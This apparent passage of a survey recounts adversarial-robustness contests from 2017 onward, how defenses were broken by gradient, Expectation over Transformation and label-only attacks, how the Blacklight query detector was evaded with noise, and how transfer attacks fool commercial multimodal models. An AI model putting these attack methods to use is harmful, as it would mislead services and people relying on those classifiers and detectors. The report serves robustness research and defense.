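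In the contest, the team resized images to between 310 and 330 pixels, flipped them at random, and averaged the network's predictions over 30 versions of each image. Because the network was the organizers' own baseline, the rise in score from 77.3% to 92.4% directly measures the effect of the randomization.

An even simpler entry took fourth place with 91.2%, about four points behind the winner. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, an independent scientist, ran each image through a two-by-two-pixel median filter, a standard tool for reducing noise in photographs, and passed the result to a group of public networks with adversarial training. Its strong showing suggests that the average score mostly rewarded defenses for spoiling perturbations that attackers had built on other networks. Berdibekov noted that the best attackers began to smooth their perturbations during the contest and could then fool filtered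 defenses 50% to 60% of the time.

### What happened when attackers had the weights

A standard attack defeated the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, used the denoiser's released code and trained weights. They treated the denoiser and the classifier as one network and ran PGD on the whole, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%, and attacks aimed at a particular wrong label succeeded every time. A standard attack was enough because the denoiser is an ordinary network whose gradients are easy to compute. The earlier tests had computed gradients for the classifier alone.

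Attackers did not need direct access to the model's gradients, either. Athalye and Carlini noted that *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) had already found the denoiser ineffective. That paper describes an attack that estimates the gradient by shifting the image slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, comparing the two losses, and averaging the result over many directions.

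Random resizing was harder to attack, and Xie and colleagues had considered attackers who knew about it. In their most demanding test, the attack had to work against 21 fixed combinations of size and position at once. Inception v3 with random resizing labeled 32.8% of the images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 10 out of 255. They dismissed an attack on all 12,528 combinations as "computationally impossible."

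Such an attack turned out to be unnecessary. In their study of obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues used a method called Expectation over Transformation, which relies on the identity

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

Here *t* is a random resizing and E is the average over all of them. Since the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, an attacker can estimate it at each step from a small random sample. Drawing new samples at each step keeps the attack from fitting to a fixed set. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% with a perturbation limit of 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 8 out of 255. An attack counted as a success only if the image fooled the classifier in ten out of ten random trials.

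This experiment used Inception v3 with ordinary training, so the 0.0% does not strictly apply to the contest entry, which used an adversarially trained network, but the entry would probably have failed too. In Xie and colleagues' own tests without the random resizing, iterative attacks with access to that network's weights reduced its accuracy to below 1%. Almost all of the protection against such attacks therefore came from the resizing, which Athalye and colleagues later broke.

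Seven defenses in the study, including random resizing, relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from a defense's design. Athalye and colleagues identified three causes of obfuscated gradients and found a way to overcome each.

| Cause | What goes wrong for the attacker | Way around it | Example, with a budget of 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step such as rounding has no useful slope | Run the real step forward, but compute the gradient through a smooth substitute | Thermometer encoding, which turns each brightness into a row of zeros and ones, with adversarial training: 80% reported, 30% under attack |
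| Stochastic gradients | Each gradient reflects only one random draw | Average over many draws | Random resizing: 32.8% reported, 0.0% under attack |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long, repeated computation makes the gradient tiny or enormous | Rewrite the problem to avoid the long computation, or use a smooth substitute | PixelDefend, which moves each image toward a more typical one: 46% reported, 9% under attack |

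The study also lists warning signs of gradient masking. Masking is likely if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, or if an attack without access to the model's weights beats one with access. It is also likely if allowing larger changes to the images does not help the attacker, if allowing unlimited changes still leaves some images correctly labeled, or if random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

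The results for random resizing showed the first of these signs. In the test with 21 combinations, a one-step attack left 32.8% accuracy, while a stronger iterative attack left 62.9%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the iterative attack looked for the smallest change that worked instead of using a fixed budget. The gap was still a reason to try harder to break the defense before claiming it was robust to attackers who have the model's weights.

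Attackers can also make mistakes. In a talk on the study, Athalye and Carlini (2018) said they had reproduced the defenders' original results before showing them the new results. They acknowledged that they might still have got something wrong, and published their code so that others could check it. Someone did find an error in their version of a defense that switches off parts of a network at random. According to the *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020), they had left out a step that averages several runs. The error did not involve either of the contest's winning methods.

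### Had the defenders only claimed robustness without access?

Liao and colleagues could answer that an attack using the denoiser's weights doesn't refute their claims, because they never claimed to stop an attacker who had access to the denoiser. They concede in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks are really *oblivious* attacks, in which the attacker knows the classifier but is unaware of the defense.

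This argument is a good defense of the contest result, since the rules gave attackers no access and nothing that happened in 2018 changes the 95.3%. It doesn't work well for the paper, because the abstract states without qualification that the denoiser makes a classifier more robust to white-box attacks, and most readers would take "white-box" in its usual sense. The version published at CVPR in 2018 kept the claim, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats it.

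Athalye and Carlini also argued that robustness to oblivious attackers is of little use. Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker only to show that some defenses fail even against an attacker that weak. A serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place, and even a black-box attacker may know which defense it is and lack only its exact parameters. The contest was harder for defenders than an oblivious attack, because attackers knew there would be defenses, but easier than a normal black-box attack, because attackers could not query them.

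Liao and colleagues made the practical argument that attackers rarely get the weights of a system in use. That is reasonable for a company that keeps its model private, but weaker for a defense whose code and weights anyone can download, because an attacker can practice on the public copy. Xie and colleagues cannot use this argument, because they expected their method to work in white-box settings and tested it against attackers who knew about the random resizing.

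Attacks kept improving even without access to the defenses. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports that TSAIL's winning attack had an average success rate of 66.4% against reproductions of the contest's top defenses and the official baselines, and that a version that also varied the input image reached 73.0%. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports an average success rate of 82% against eight defenses, using images built on four networks with ordinary training. That attack looks for changes that work on many slightly shifted copies of an image, which makes them depend less on the network used to build them. These averages cover several defenses, so they do not show how well the denoiser itself performed against these attacks.

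The attacks have lasted better than the defenses. PGD, which broke the denoiser, is still the standard gradient attack, and the 2018 transfer attack kept TSAIL's momentum term and added to it. Denoising survived in a different form, built into the classifier and combined with adversarial training by the winner of a 2018 rerun, according to *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Researchers also still test new attacks on the 2017 defenses. *Improving Adversarial Transferability by Stable Diffusion* (2023) tested an attack on seven defenses, including the contest's top three. Using images built on Inception v3 alone, the attack succeeded 47.9% of the time on average, compared with 29.8% for the best of three earlier attacks.

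## What changed in 2018 when attackers could query the defense?

Attackers without a model's weights became much closer in strength to attackers with them. In the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, an attacker could send a defense up to 1,000 test images for each photograph and see the label it gave each one. All three winning defenses used adversarial training, whereas the leading defenses of 2017 had mostly cleaned or shifted images before classifying them.

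### The rules and the cost of testing

The organizers thought the 2017 format, which relied on attacks transferring between models, had been too easy on defenders. In their contest proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued that a generic attack is much easier to resist than one built for a particular model. They showed attackers only the model's predicted label because deployed systems often reveal nothing else.

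The contest used Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 color photographs, each 64 by 64 pixels, in 200 categories. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, a chapter on the results, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) explained that full-size ImageNet would have required too much computing power for many teams, and that even people struggle to recognize some CIFAR-10 images. The organizers collected the test photographs themselves and kept them secret.

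Defenses had to give the same answer whenever they received the same image, which ruled out random resizing like that used by the second-place defense in 2017. They were also not allowed to remember earlier queries. Otherwise, a defense could have stored the original photograph when an attacker first submitted it, recognized the altered version as a near-copy, and repeated its earlier answer.

The contest ran from July 18 to November 1, 2018. Teams could submit up to five programs a day in each track, and the system tested each one on 200 images against the five best opponents so far. Twice during the contest, the organizers re-ranked all entries and chose a new top five, so attackers and defenders could respond to each other's progress. A final ranking on 500 new images decided the winners. Scores were based on the median size of the change needed to fool a model.

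Brendel and colleagues calculated that running 100 attacks against 100 defenses on 200 images, with 1,000 queries per image, would take 2 billion queries. At the limit of 40 milliseconds per query, that is 80 million seconds, or about 925 days on one graphics processor (GPU). To reduce this, they held elimination rounds. Every attack was first run against every defense on only 10 images, and the better half of each side went on to a round with 20 images. This continued until ten attacks and ten defenses remained for the full test on 200 images. The second round has a quarter of the pairings and twice as many images, so it takes half as long as the first, about 23 GPU-days instead of 46. The whole procedure takes at most 82 GPU-days. The drawback is that a good program could do badly on the first 10 images by chance and be eliminated.

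The contest drew more than 3,000 submissions. The defense track had 352 participants, the untargeted attack track had 96, and the targeted attack track had 63. Amazon donated $65,000 worth of computing time for the evaluation, and AIcrowd lists $15,000 in cloud credits as prizes.

### The Boundary Attack

An attacker who sees only labels has little to go on, because most small changes to an image leave the label as it was. Three of the organizers had already published a way around this. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that already has the wrong label and gradually makes it more like the original:

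1. Find a starting image. An untargeted attack tries random noise until the model gives a wrong label. A targeted attack starts from any picture to which the model gives the target label.
2. Take a small random step sideways, to an image that is just as far from the original.
3. Take a small step toward the original.
4. Ask the model for its label. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image; otherwise, return to the previous one.
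5. Adjust the step sizes and repeat from step 2, until the steps toward the original shrink to almost nothing.

The image thus moves along the decision boundary, the surface that separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are too long, and the attack shortens them.

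On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those of the best gradient attacks, but it needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image, while the contest allowed only 1,000. Each step is small, so 1,000 queries allow limited progress. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) used a version of the attack on ImageNet in which each successful step reduced the distance to the original image by at most 0.2%. Even if all 1,000 queries succeeded, about 14% of the starting distance (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) would remain, and in practice many steps fail.

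Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on defensive distillation to show that the attack gets past gradient masking. Defensive distillation is an older defense that pushes a network's probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient vanishes. A one-step gradient attack failed on the distilled networks. The Boundary Attack still worked, although the changes it found were about 8% larger than for an ordinary network on MNIST and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10.

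### How the winning attacks saved queries

Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann won the untargeted track by taking search directions from substitute models instead of choosing them at random. They ran two gradient attacks on each of their own eleven networks, which gave them 22 directions without using any queries. For each direction, their program increased the size of the change until the target model's label changed, then used binary search to find where the label switched. Brunner and colleagues typically needed fewer than ten queries for a similar search, so 22 searches would leave most of the 1,000 queries for refining the best result with the Boundary Attack. Adversarially trained substitutes gave better directions than ordinary ones. The pair came third in the targeted track, where the method often found nothing and the program submitted a training image of the target category instead.

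Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong, who came second in the untargeted track, made the search space smaller with what they called an evolutionary attack. A Tiny ImageNet picture has 12,288 values (64 × 64 pixels in three colors). Their program drew random noise on a 10 × 10 grid in three colors, or 300 values. It smoothly enlarged this noise to 40 × 40 pixels and placed it in the middle of the picture, on the assumption that changes to the main object matter most. It took random steps like those of the Boundary Attack, but tracked which of the 300 values had changed most in successful steps and varied those more in later steps.

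Brunner and Frederik Diehl took second place in the targeted track with *low-frequency* noise, which changes gradually from one pixel to the next. They had noticed that the best defenses of 2017 mostly removed fine-grained noise. Their attack drew its sideways steps from Perlin noise, a cloudy pattern used in computer graphics, and tilted each step toward the gradient of two baseline models the organizers had supplied. After 1,000 queries against the top five defenses, the median distance from the original image was 20.2 for the plain Boundary Attack, 15.1 with Perlin noise, and 9.5 with both Perlin noise and the gradients.

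Perlin noise helped even without a walk along the boundary. Brunner and colleagues also entered a program in the untargeted track that only guessed at random and reduced the distance whenever a guess succeeded. Its median distance was 11.15 with ordinary noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise, the latter enough for the top ten. The five best scores on AIcrowd's untargeted leaderboard range from 1.600 to 2.293. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value by 0.014, or 3.7 on a scale of 0 to 255, gives a distance of 1.6.

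The winner of the targeted track, a team from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University, relied little on queries. Its published algorithm runs three gradient attacks on the team's own robust networks, checks which images fool the target, and submits the one of those closest to the original. Brunner and colleagues reported that most winning attacks were variants of PGD transfer attacks built on large groups of adversarially trained networks. Better substitute models therefore probably account for much of the attackers' progress, alongside the queries.

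### TRADES, the winning defense

The Petuum and Carnegie Mellon team also won the defense track, with a form of adversarial training called TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided a model's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across the decision boundary.

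Reducing one part can increase the other. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are points on a line divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that learns the stripes perfectly makes no natural errors, but an attacker who can move any point by ε can always reach a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

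TRADES lets the developer choose a balance between the two. It trains the network to minimize

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_{x′} L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

where f(x) is the output of a network with weights θ for the original image, *y* is the correct label and x′ is any version of the image within the perturbation budget. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalizes the network if a permitted change alters its output, whether or not the original answer was right. By contrast, the method of Mądry and colleagues has a single term, which compares the output for the altered image with the correct label. Because the second term of TRADES needs no label, developers can also compute it on unlabeled pictures.

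The search for x′ uses PGD, but it has to start from a slightly shifted image because the two outputs are identical at the original image. The gradient there is zero, which gives PGD no direction to follow.

In TRADES, the number λ sets the balance between accuracy under attack and accuracy on unaltered photographs. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 for a small network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. With the larger architecture that Mądry and colleagues had used, TRADES reached 56.6% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 47.0% for the older model. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 84.9%, compared with 87.3% for the older model. Later attacks lowered the older model's accuracy under attack by about three points, so the true figure for TRADES is probably also below 56.6%.

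For the contest, the team combined the logits of three TRADES networks, with the largest counting for half. On average, attackers needed changes 11.41% larger to fool this entry than to fool the runner-up. The runner-up also used adversarial training, but its training data included adversarial examples built on other networks. Rony and Hafemann, who came third, trained on the closest adversarial example to each image instead of the one with the highest loss.

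### How the winners did against attackers with the weights

After the contest, Brendel and colleagues tested the three winning defenses and two baseline models against three groups of attacks: the organizers' five baseline attacks, the five best untargeted entries, and four white-box gradient attacks with full access to the weights. With only 1,000 queries per image, the winning attacks came much closer in strength to the white-box attacks than the baseline attacks did. The winning defenses were much more robust than the baseline models under the contest's rules, but kept little of this advantage against white-box attacks.

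One likely reason is that so many of the attacks used substitute models. A defense can do well against these attacks because its weaknesses differ from those of the substitutes, but this difference no longer helps once the attacker has the weights. Still, keeping a small part of the advantage is better than losing all protection, as the 2017 winner's denoiser did.

The smallest changes that fooled the winning defenses were sometimes hard to see and sometimes obvious, but the organizers judged that they would not mislead a person. Targeted attacks needed much larger changes, which sometimes contained recognizable features of the target category, such as dog faces or parts of a pizza.

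### Query efficiency since 2018

Label-only attacks now need far fewer queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares its own attacks with many older ones, including published versions of the two entries that placed second in 2018. The table gives the average L2 distance for untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, an undefended ImageNet network.

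| Attack | Year published | Uses substitute models | After 2,000 queries | After 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Boundary Attack (Brunner and colleagues) | 2018 | Yes | 28.44 | 14.19 |
| Evolutionary attack (Cheng and Dong's method) | 2019 | No | 42.66 | 10.84 |
| CGBA-H | 2023 | No | 15.12 | 4.10 |
| ARS-OPT-S (Xu and colleagues) | 2025 | No | 25.02 | 3.92 |
| PARS-OPT (Xu and colleagues) | 2025 | Yes, two | 9.91 | 3.05 |

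PARS-OPT did better with 2,000 queries than either of the 2018 methods did with 10,000. Like TSAIL's 2017 attack, it uses momentum, which it combines with directions from substitute models.

Other recent attacks succeed with even fewer queries. The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses a starting direction from the picture's mix of coarse and fine detail, which takes no queries. When it could change each pixel value by up to 5% of its range, it fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 66% of 200 images within 100 queries and on 97.5% within 1,000. On image-labeling services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga, it succeeded 75% to 100% of the time, with about 20 queries on average.

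Adversarially trained networks were much harder to attack. With 1,000 queries, the best version of the attack succeeded on 50.5% of images against a robust ImageNet network and 22.5% against a robust CIFAR-10 network. On both networks, this was only a few percentage points better than RayS, a 2020 attack, so most of the recent reduction in queries applies to undefended models.

The contest banned memory, so defenses could not look for long runs of nearly identical queries, as a real service could. Liu and colleagues tested their attack on one such detector, Blacklight, which caught six older attacks at least 95% of the time. It also caught the new attack in more than three quarters of cases. When they added random noise to the queries, the detection rate fell to zero, and the attack succeeded on up to 43% of images within 100 queries.

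Targeted attacks are still harder, partly because it is difficult to find a direction that leads to the chosen category. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ImageNet by raising or lowering every pixel value by the same amount, in the direction of another picture. This reached the target category about 10% of the time when the other picture belonged to that category, and 0.5% of the time when it did not. The paper's attack generates many directions from pictures of the target category and tests each with one query. When limited to between 500 and 5,000 queries, it had a higher success rate than five earlier attacks, including against models trained with TRADES.

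## How far did the bird-or-bicycle challenge get?

The challenge got through its warm-up, but there is no sign that the main contest ever opened. In *unrestricted adversarial examples* (2018), Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that people agreed showed a bird or a bicycle. A defense would lose if it gave even one confident wrong answer. By December 2019, one entry had scored 100% on every preliminary test.

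### The case against small budgets

The contests of 2017 and 2018 all limited or measured how much an attacker changed an existing image. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, objected that real attackers often face no such limit. They can take a new photograph, edit several pictures together or render a scene with 3D software. Limiting attackers to small changes is convenient for researchers because a barely changed picture presumably keeps its old label, so nobody has to check it again.

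Like the MNIST model, a classifier made robust to small changes in every pixel may still fail against other changes. For example, rotating a picture slightly changes many pixel values by far more than any usual perturbation budget allows.

Brown and colleagues also tried to calculate what share of all possible images the small-budget attacks cover. They assumed an image of 229 by 229 pixels (52,441 in total), each with one of 256 values. With a budget of 16, each pixel can take about 32 values, an eighth of the total, so the share of all images within the budget of one picture is 1/8 to the power of 52,441. Multiplying this by the 40,152 test images in ImageNet gives the share within the budget of at least one of them. The published figure is 1 in 10^4494, but the paper's formula gives about 1 in 10^47,354.

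Either figure shows only that a model could be perfectly robust within the budget and still be untested on almost every possible input. Almost all of those inputs look like television static, and the contest would have thrown them out. The figure also depends mostly on resolution. For the 10,000 MNIST test digits, which have 784 pixels each, the same formula gives about 1 in 10^704, but small budgets don't describe real attackers any better when the pictures are small. For these reasons, the rotated photograph is a better argument than the count.

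Small budgets are still useful. Rando, Carlini and colleagues described robustness within a budget as necessary but not sufficient, and pointed out that a shared limit lets researchers compare methods numerically. Brown and colleagues knew in 2018 that one could object to starting on the large problem before the field had solved the small one, so they made the rest of the task as easy as they could.

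### The rules

For each image, a defense had to answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. Brown and colleagues chose this task because people find it trivial and ordinary classifiers can get every normal test photograph right, but a few handwritten rules could not solve it. A defense was allowed to abstain on every image from an attacker. They gave the example of a home assistant that has misheard who should receive a private message. It can ask if it is unsure, but will send the message to the wrong person if it is confident in its mistake.

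A defense that always abstained would never make a mistake, so defenses also had to pass a test on a private set of ordinary photographs. The main text of the proposal sets the passing mark at 80% accuracy. The appendix is stricter, requiring perfect accuracy on 80% of the photographs and allowing abstention on the other 20%.

The rules allowed a defense to answer only when a picture closely resembled the ordinary photographs and to abstain on anything odd. A reliable detector of odd pictures would have been an achievement, but it would be less useful where innocent pictures vary more than they did in the private set. A team might also have tried to learn the private photographs by submitting many models and comparing their scores. The organizers reserved the right to run extra tests, and cited a Baidu team that an AI competition had barred in 2015.

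Attackers would have had the weights and the training code. Each new defense would also have had to withstand every adversarial image already submitted, so the test would have become harder over time. The largest prize was for the first defense to survive 90 days.

Attackers did not have to start from a labeled photograph, so people had to decide what each picture showed. At least three judges would say whether it contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle. They could answer "definitely" only if they were confident that no other judge would guess the opposite. A picture counted only if every judge said it definitely contained one and definitely did not contain the other. The object also had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. Photorealistic computer renderings were allowed, but paintings and toys were not.

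"Unrestricted" therefore applied more to the attacker's methods than to the pictures, which had to be rather plain. Human judging avoids the problem that Tramèr and colleagues later found with MNIST, where permitted changes could alter the correct label. But it's slow. A team could submit at most ten attacks a day, whereas an entry to the MNIST challenge contained 10,000 images.

### The warm-up

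The organizers first wanted to see whether anyone could beat three fixed attacks. The first used SPSA, the gradient-estimating attack from *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, to make 1,000 images. The second used the Boundary Attack on 100 images. For the third, the organizers tried many combinations of rotation and shift on each of 1,000 images. They later added a test with common forms of image damage.

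The table shows accuracy at 80% coverage, where coverage is the share of images that a model answers instead of abstaining.

| Entry | Date | Ordinary photographs | Common damage | Rotation and shift | SPSA | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain baseline, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Google Brain baseline, trained on birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
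| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Both baselines did very badly under the attacks that make small pixel changes, even though they could skip a fifth of the images. On the warm-up's second dataset, a small network trained with PGD had 19.6% accuracy under SPSA and 0% under each of the other two attacks.

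TRADESv2 came from Hongyang Zhang of Carnegie Mellon and Xin Li of Lehigh University, and shared its name with the method that had won the NeurIPS 2018 defense track. Its scores were much better than the baselines' but would not have been good enough for the main contest, where a defense lost if it made a single confident mistake. The main contest would also have required the code to be public, which it was not.

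The perfect entry came from Chongli Qin of DeepMind and Jonathan Uesato, one of the inventors of the SPSA attack. Its name refers to a method from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019). The method adds a training penalty that keeps the loss closer to linear as the image moves away from a training example. When the loss is nearly linear, an attack with few steps finds almost the same adversarial example as one with many steps, so training takes less time. The penalty also discourages gradient masking.

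On the full ImageNet task, Qin and colleagues reported 47% accuracy, a record at the time, under a strong white-box attack with a budget of 4 out of 255. The gap between 47% and 100% probably has several causes. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, many of them similar, while birds and bicycles have little in common. The warm-up also let a model abstain on its hardest images, and its attacks were fixed in advance.

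### Why a perfect score proved little

Brown and colleagues had expected that some entries would beat the warm-up without being robust, and they wrote one themselves to demonstrate this. Its three lines of code add a little random noise to the image, run an ordinary classifier, and replace the classifier's scores with a 1 for the higher-scoring label and a 0 for the other.

The noise stops the Boundary Attack because it changes with each query, which slightly shifts the boundary between "bird" and "bicycle". The rounding of scores to exactly 0 or 1 stops SPSA because a small change to the image usually leaves the score unchanged, so the estimated gradient is zero.

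The trick left the underlying classifier as easy to fool as before. Anyone able to read the code could attack the original scores and average over the noise, as Athalye and colleagues had done with random resizing earlier that year. The trick did nothing against rotations and shifts, because the organizers found those by trying every combination on a grid, which doesn't require gradients or following the decision boundary.

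A model could therefore score 100% on the two pixel attacks whether or not it was robust. The 2019 entry had public code, used a method that penalizes gradient masking, and also passed the rotation test, which is some reason to trust it more than the three-line entry. But only the main contest would have exposed it to people trying to break that particular model.

### What happened next

After the 2019 entry, the organizers wrote on the project's front page that they were checking the result with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. The notice is still there. According to a listing of the code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, the code was last changed on September 17, 2020. By December 2025 the repository belonged to the GitHub account of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and had 19 open issues. The organizers do not seem to have publicly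 announced that they had stopped or explained why.

Rando, Carlini and colleagues later took a different position from the proposal, though they didn't mention the contest. They argued that research meant to advance scientific understanding should concentrate on narrow, formal problems, such as those with small limits on pixel changes. If researchers can't make progress on these, they wrote, they have little hope with vaguer problems. Bird-or-bicycle falls between the two kinds, since its rule for winning is exact but the set of permitted pictures has no mathematical definition.

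The phrase "unrestricted adversarial examples" remained in use after the contest, and Alibaba used it for another contest in 2021. But its meaning has narrowed. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define such an example as an altered version of an existing image that people still label correctly and believe is unaltered. They showed 346 people the output of six attacks, three that changed colors and three that used diffusion models (a type of image generator), and found that none of the six produced images that passed as unaltered. Under the 2018 rules, visible tampering would not have mattered if every judge still saw a plain, realistic bird.

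### Could a classifier pass today?

Nobody appears to have shown that one could, and two studies from late 2026 suggest that it would be difficult. The closer of the two to the bird-or-bicycle task is *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and searched an image generator for pictures on which two of them disagreed as confidently as possible. The categories were four animals, including a bird, and four vehicles. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, giving ten judgments for each of the 1,008 pictures.

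The four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance, while the majority view of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be close to 50% because the two compared on each picture always disagreed, so each human choice matched exactly one of them. The experiment did show that people mostly agreed with one another, so most pictures exposed a real error by one of the two classifiers, and that none of the four was clearly better than the rest.

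A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. The pictures weren't designed to fool these models, but the models still got many of them wrong. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

The bird-or-bicycle rules would have been more lenient toward the classifiers. Reznik and colleagues did not let the classifiers abstain, and their participants had to pick a label even when they were guessing. The contest's requirement that judges be unanimous would have excluded many of the pictures. But the search used only the classifiers' outputs, while contest attackers would also have had the weights. The strongest of the four models was only 62.3% accurate under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, so attackers would not have needed an unusual picture to make it fail.

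A general-purpose AI model that accepts images would be an obvious entrant now, since it could be told to answer "bird", "bicycle" or "unsure". Such models remain vulnerable to small changes in an image. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) slightly altered pictures, without querying the target models, so that a model would respond as if it saw a different scene. The attack worked 77.1% of the time on average across ten leading commercial models, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably help.

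Those models were describing pictures and answering questions about them, which is harder than choosing between two labels with the option to abstain. A cautious model might abstain on most of the altered pictures. But the attacker could enter any slightly altered photograph of an obvious bird, and would need only one that the model confidently called a bicycle.

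## What did the contests run by GeekPwn, Alibaba and Tsinghua University add?

The contests run by GeekPwn, Alibaba and Tsinghua University mainly produced better attacks. In its own tests, the team that won both attack tracks in 2018 fooled the two best defenses of 2017 almost every time. Entrants in a 2021 contest found ways to concentrate a fixed amount of computation on the images where it could make a difference. The contests contributed less on defense. Only those of 2018 and 2019 accepted defenses, and the defense that won in 2018 later fell to 7.5% accuracy in an independent test.

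### CAAD 2018

GeekPwn is a hacking contest held in Shanghai. In 2018 it hosted the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD), which Kurakin and Goodfellow launched with Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. GeekPwn (2018) reported that nearly 100 teams competed for $100,000 in prizes. The 2017 entrants had to publish their code, so everyone could start from the winning programs. The rules were almost the same as in 2017, but the perturbation budget rose to 32 out of 255, twice the previous maximum, and attacks had one second per image instead of five, on a faster GPU.

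Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, described how they won both attack tracks. In a practice round, they entered TSAIL's 2017 attack, cut from ten steps to seven to meet the time limit, and came seventh. They then switched to the approach that had taken fourth place in 2017, a network trained in advance to turn ordinary pictures into adversarial ones. Nearly all the computation happens before the contest, so the time limit hardly matters. The network had been trained for a budget of 16, so they simply doubled the changes it made.

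Targeted attacks were harder. Even with 1,000 steps, the 2017 attack never got the guided denoiser to give the chosen label. The team changed the attack to resize the image at random, as the 2017 runner-up's defense had done, and to blur the gradient so that neighboring pixels changed together. Blurring alone raised the success rate against the denoiser from 0% to 62.9%. Sharma and colleagues could not fully explain why blurring worked so well. The translation-invariant attack published in 2019 also smooths the gradient.

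The table shows the team's own tests on 1,000 images, with both years' attacks kept within the 2018 time limit.

| Target | Any wrong label: 2017 attack | Any wrong label: 2018 attack | Chosen label: 2017 attack | Chosen label: 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser (first in 2017) | 69.9% | 100% | 0% | 62.0% |
| Random resizing (second in 2017) | 71.5% | 99.9% | 0.05% | 58.4% |
| NASNet, an undefended network | 92.9% | 100% | 0.12% | 45.9% |
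| The team's two-bit defense | 60.4% | 98.0% | 0% | 0.15% |

The two-bit defense kept only the two most significant bits of each pixel value, which leaves four brightness levels. Each level covers 64 values, so a change of 32 pushes about half of them into the next level, although Sharma and colleagues wrote that the defense would remove any change of up to 32. The defense also did badly against their own attack, so they added random noise and a rule. Their attack network made most classifiers output "jigsaw puzzle" whatever the picture showed, so when that was the top label, the defense returned the second-ranked label instead. The rule raised accuracy against their own attack from 23.8% to 42.0%, and the entry came third. They acknowledged that the rule worked only because they knew the attack perfectly.

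CAAD also scored defenses more strictly, counting an image as correct only if the defense correctly labeled every attacker's version of it. According to *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, the winning entry, from Facebook AI Research and Johns Hopkins University, scored 50.6% against 48 attackers. TSAIL came second with 40.8%, and every other team scored below 10%. Under the same rule, TSAIL's 2017 defense scored 0.04% against the five best attacks from 2017, compared with its official average of 95.3%. The larger perturbation limit accounts for some of that drop. Excluding two of the five attacks raised the score to 13.4%.

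The winners put denoising blocks inside the classifier. In each block, the network replaces the features at one position in the image with a weighted average over all positions:

yᵢ = (1/C) · Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

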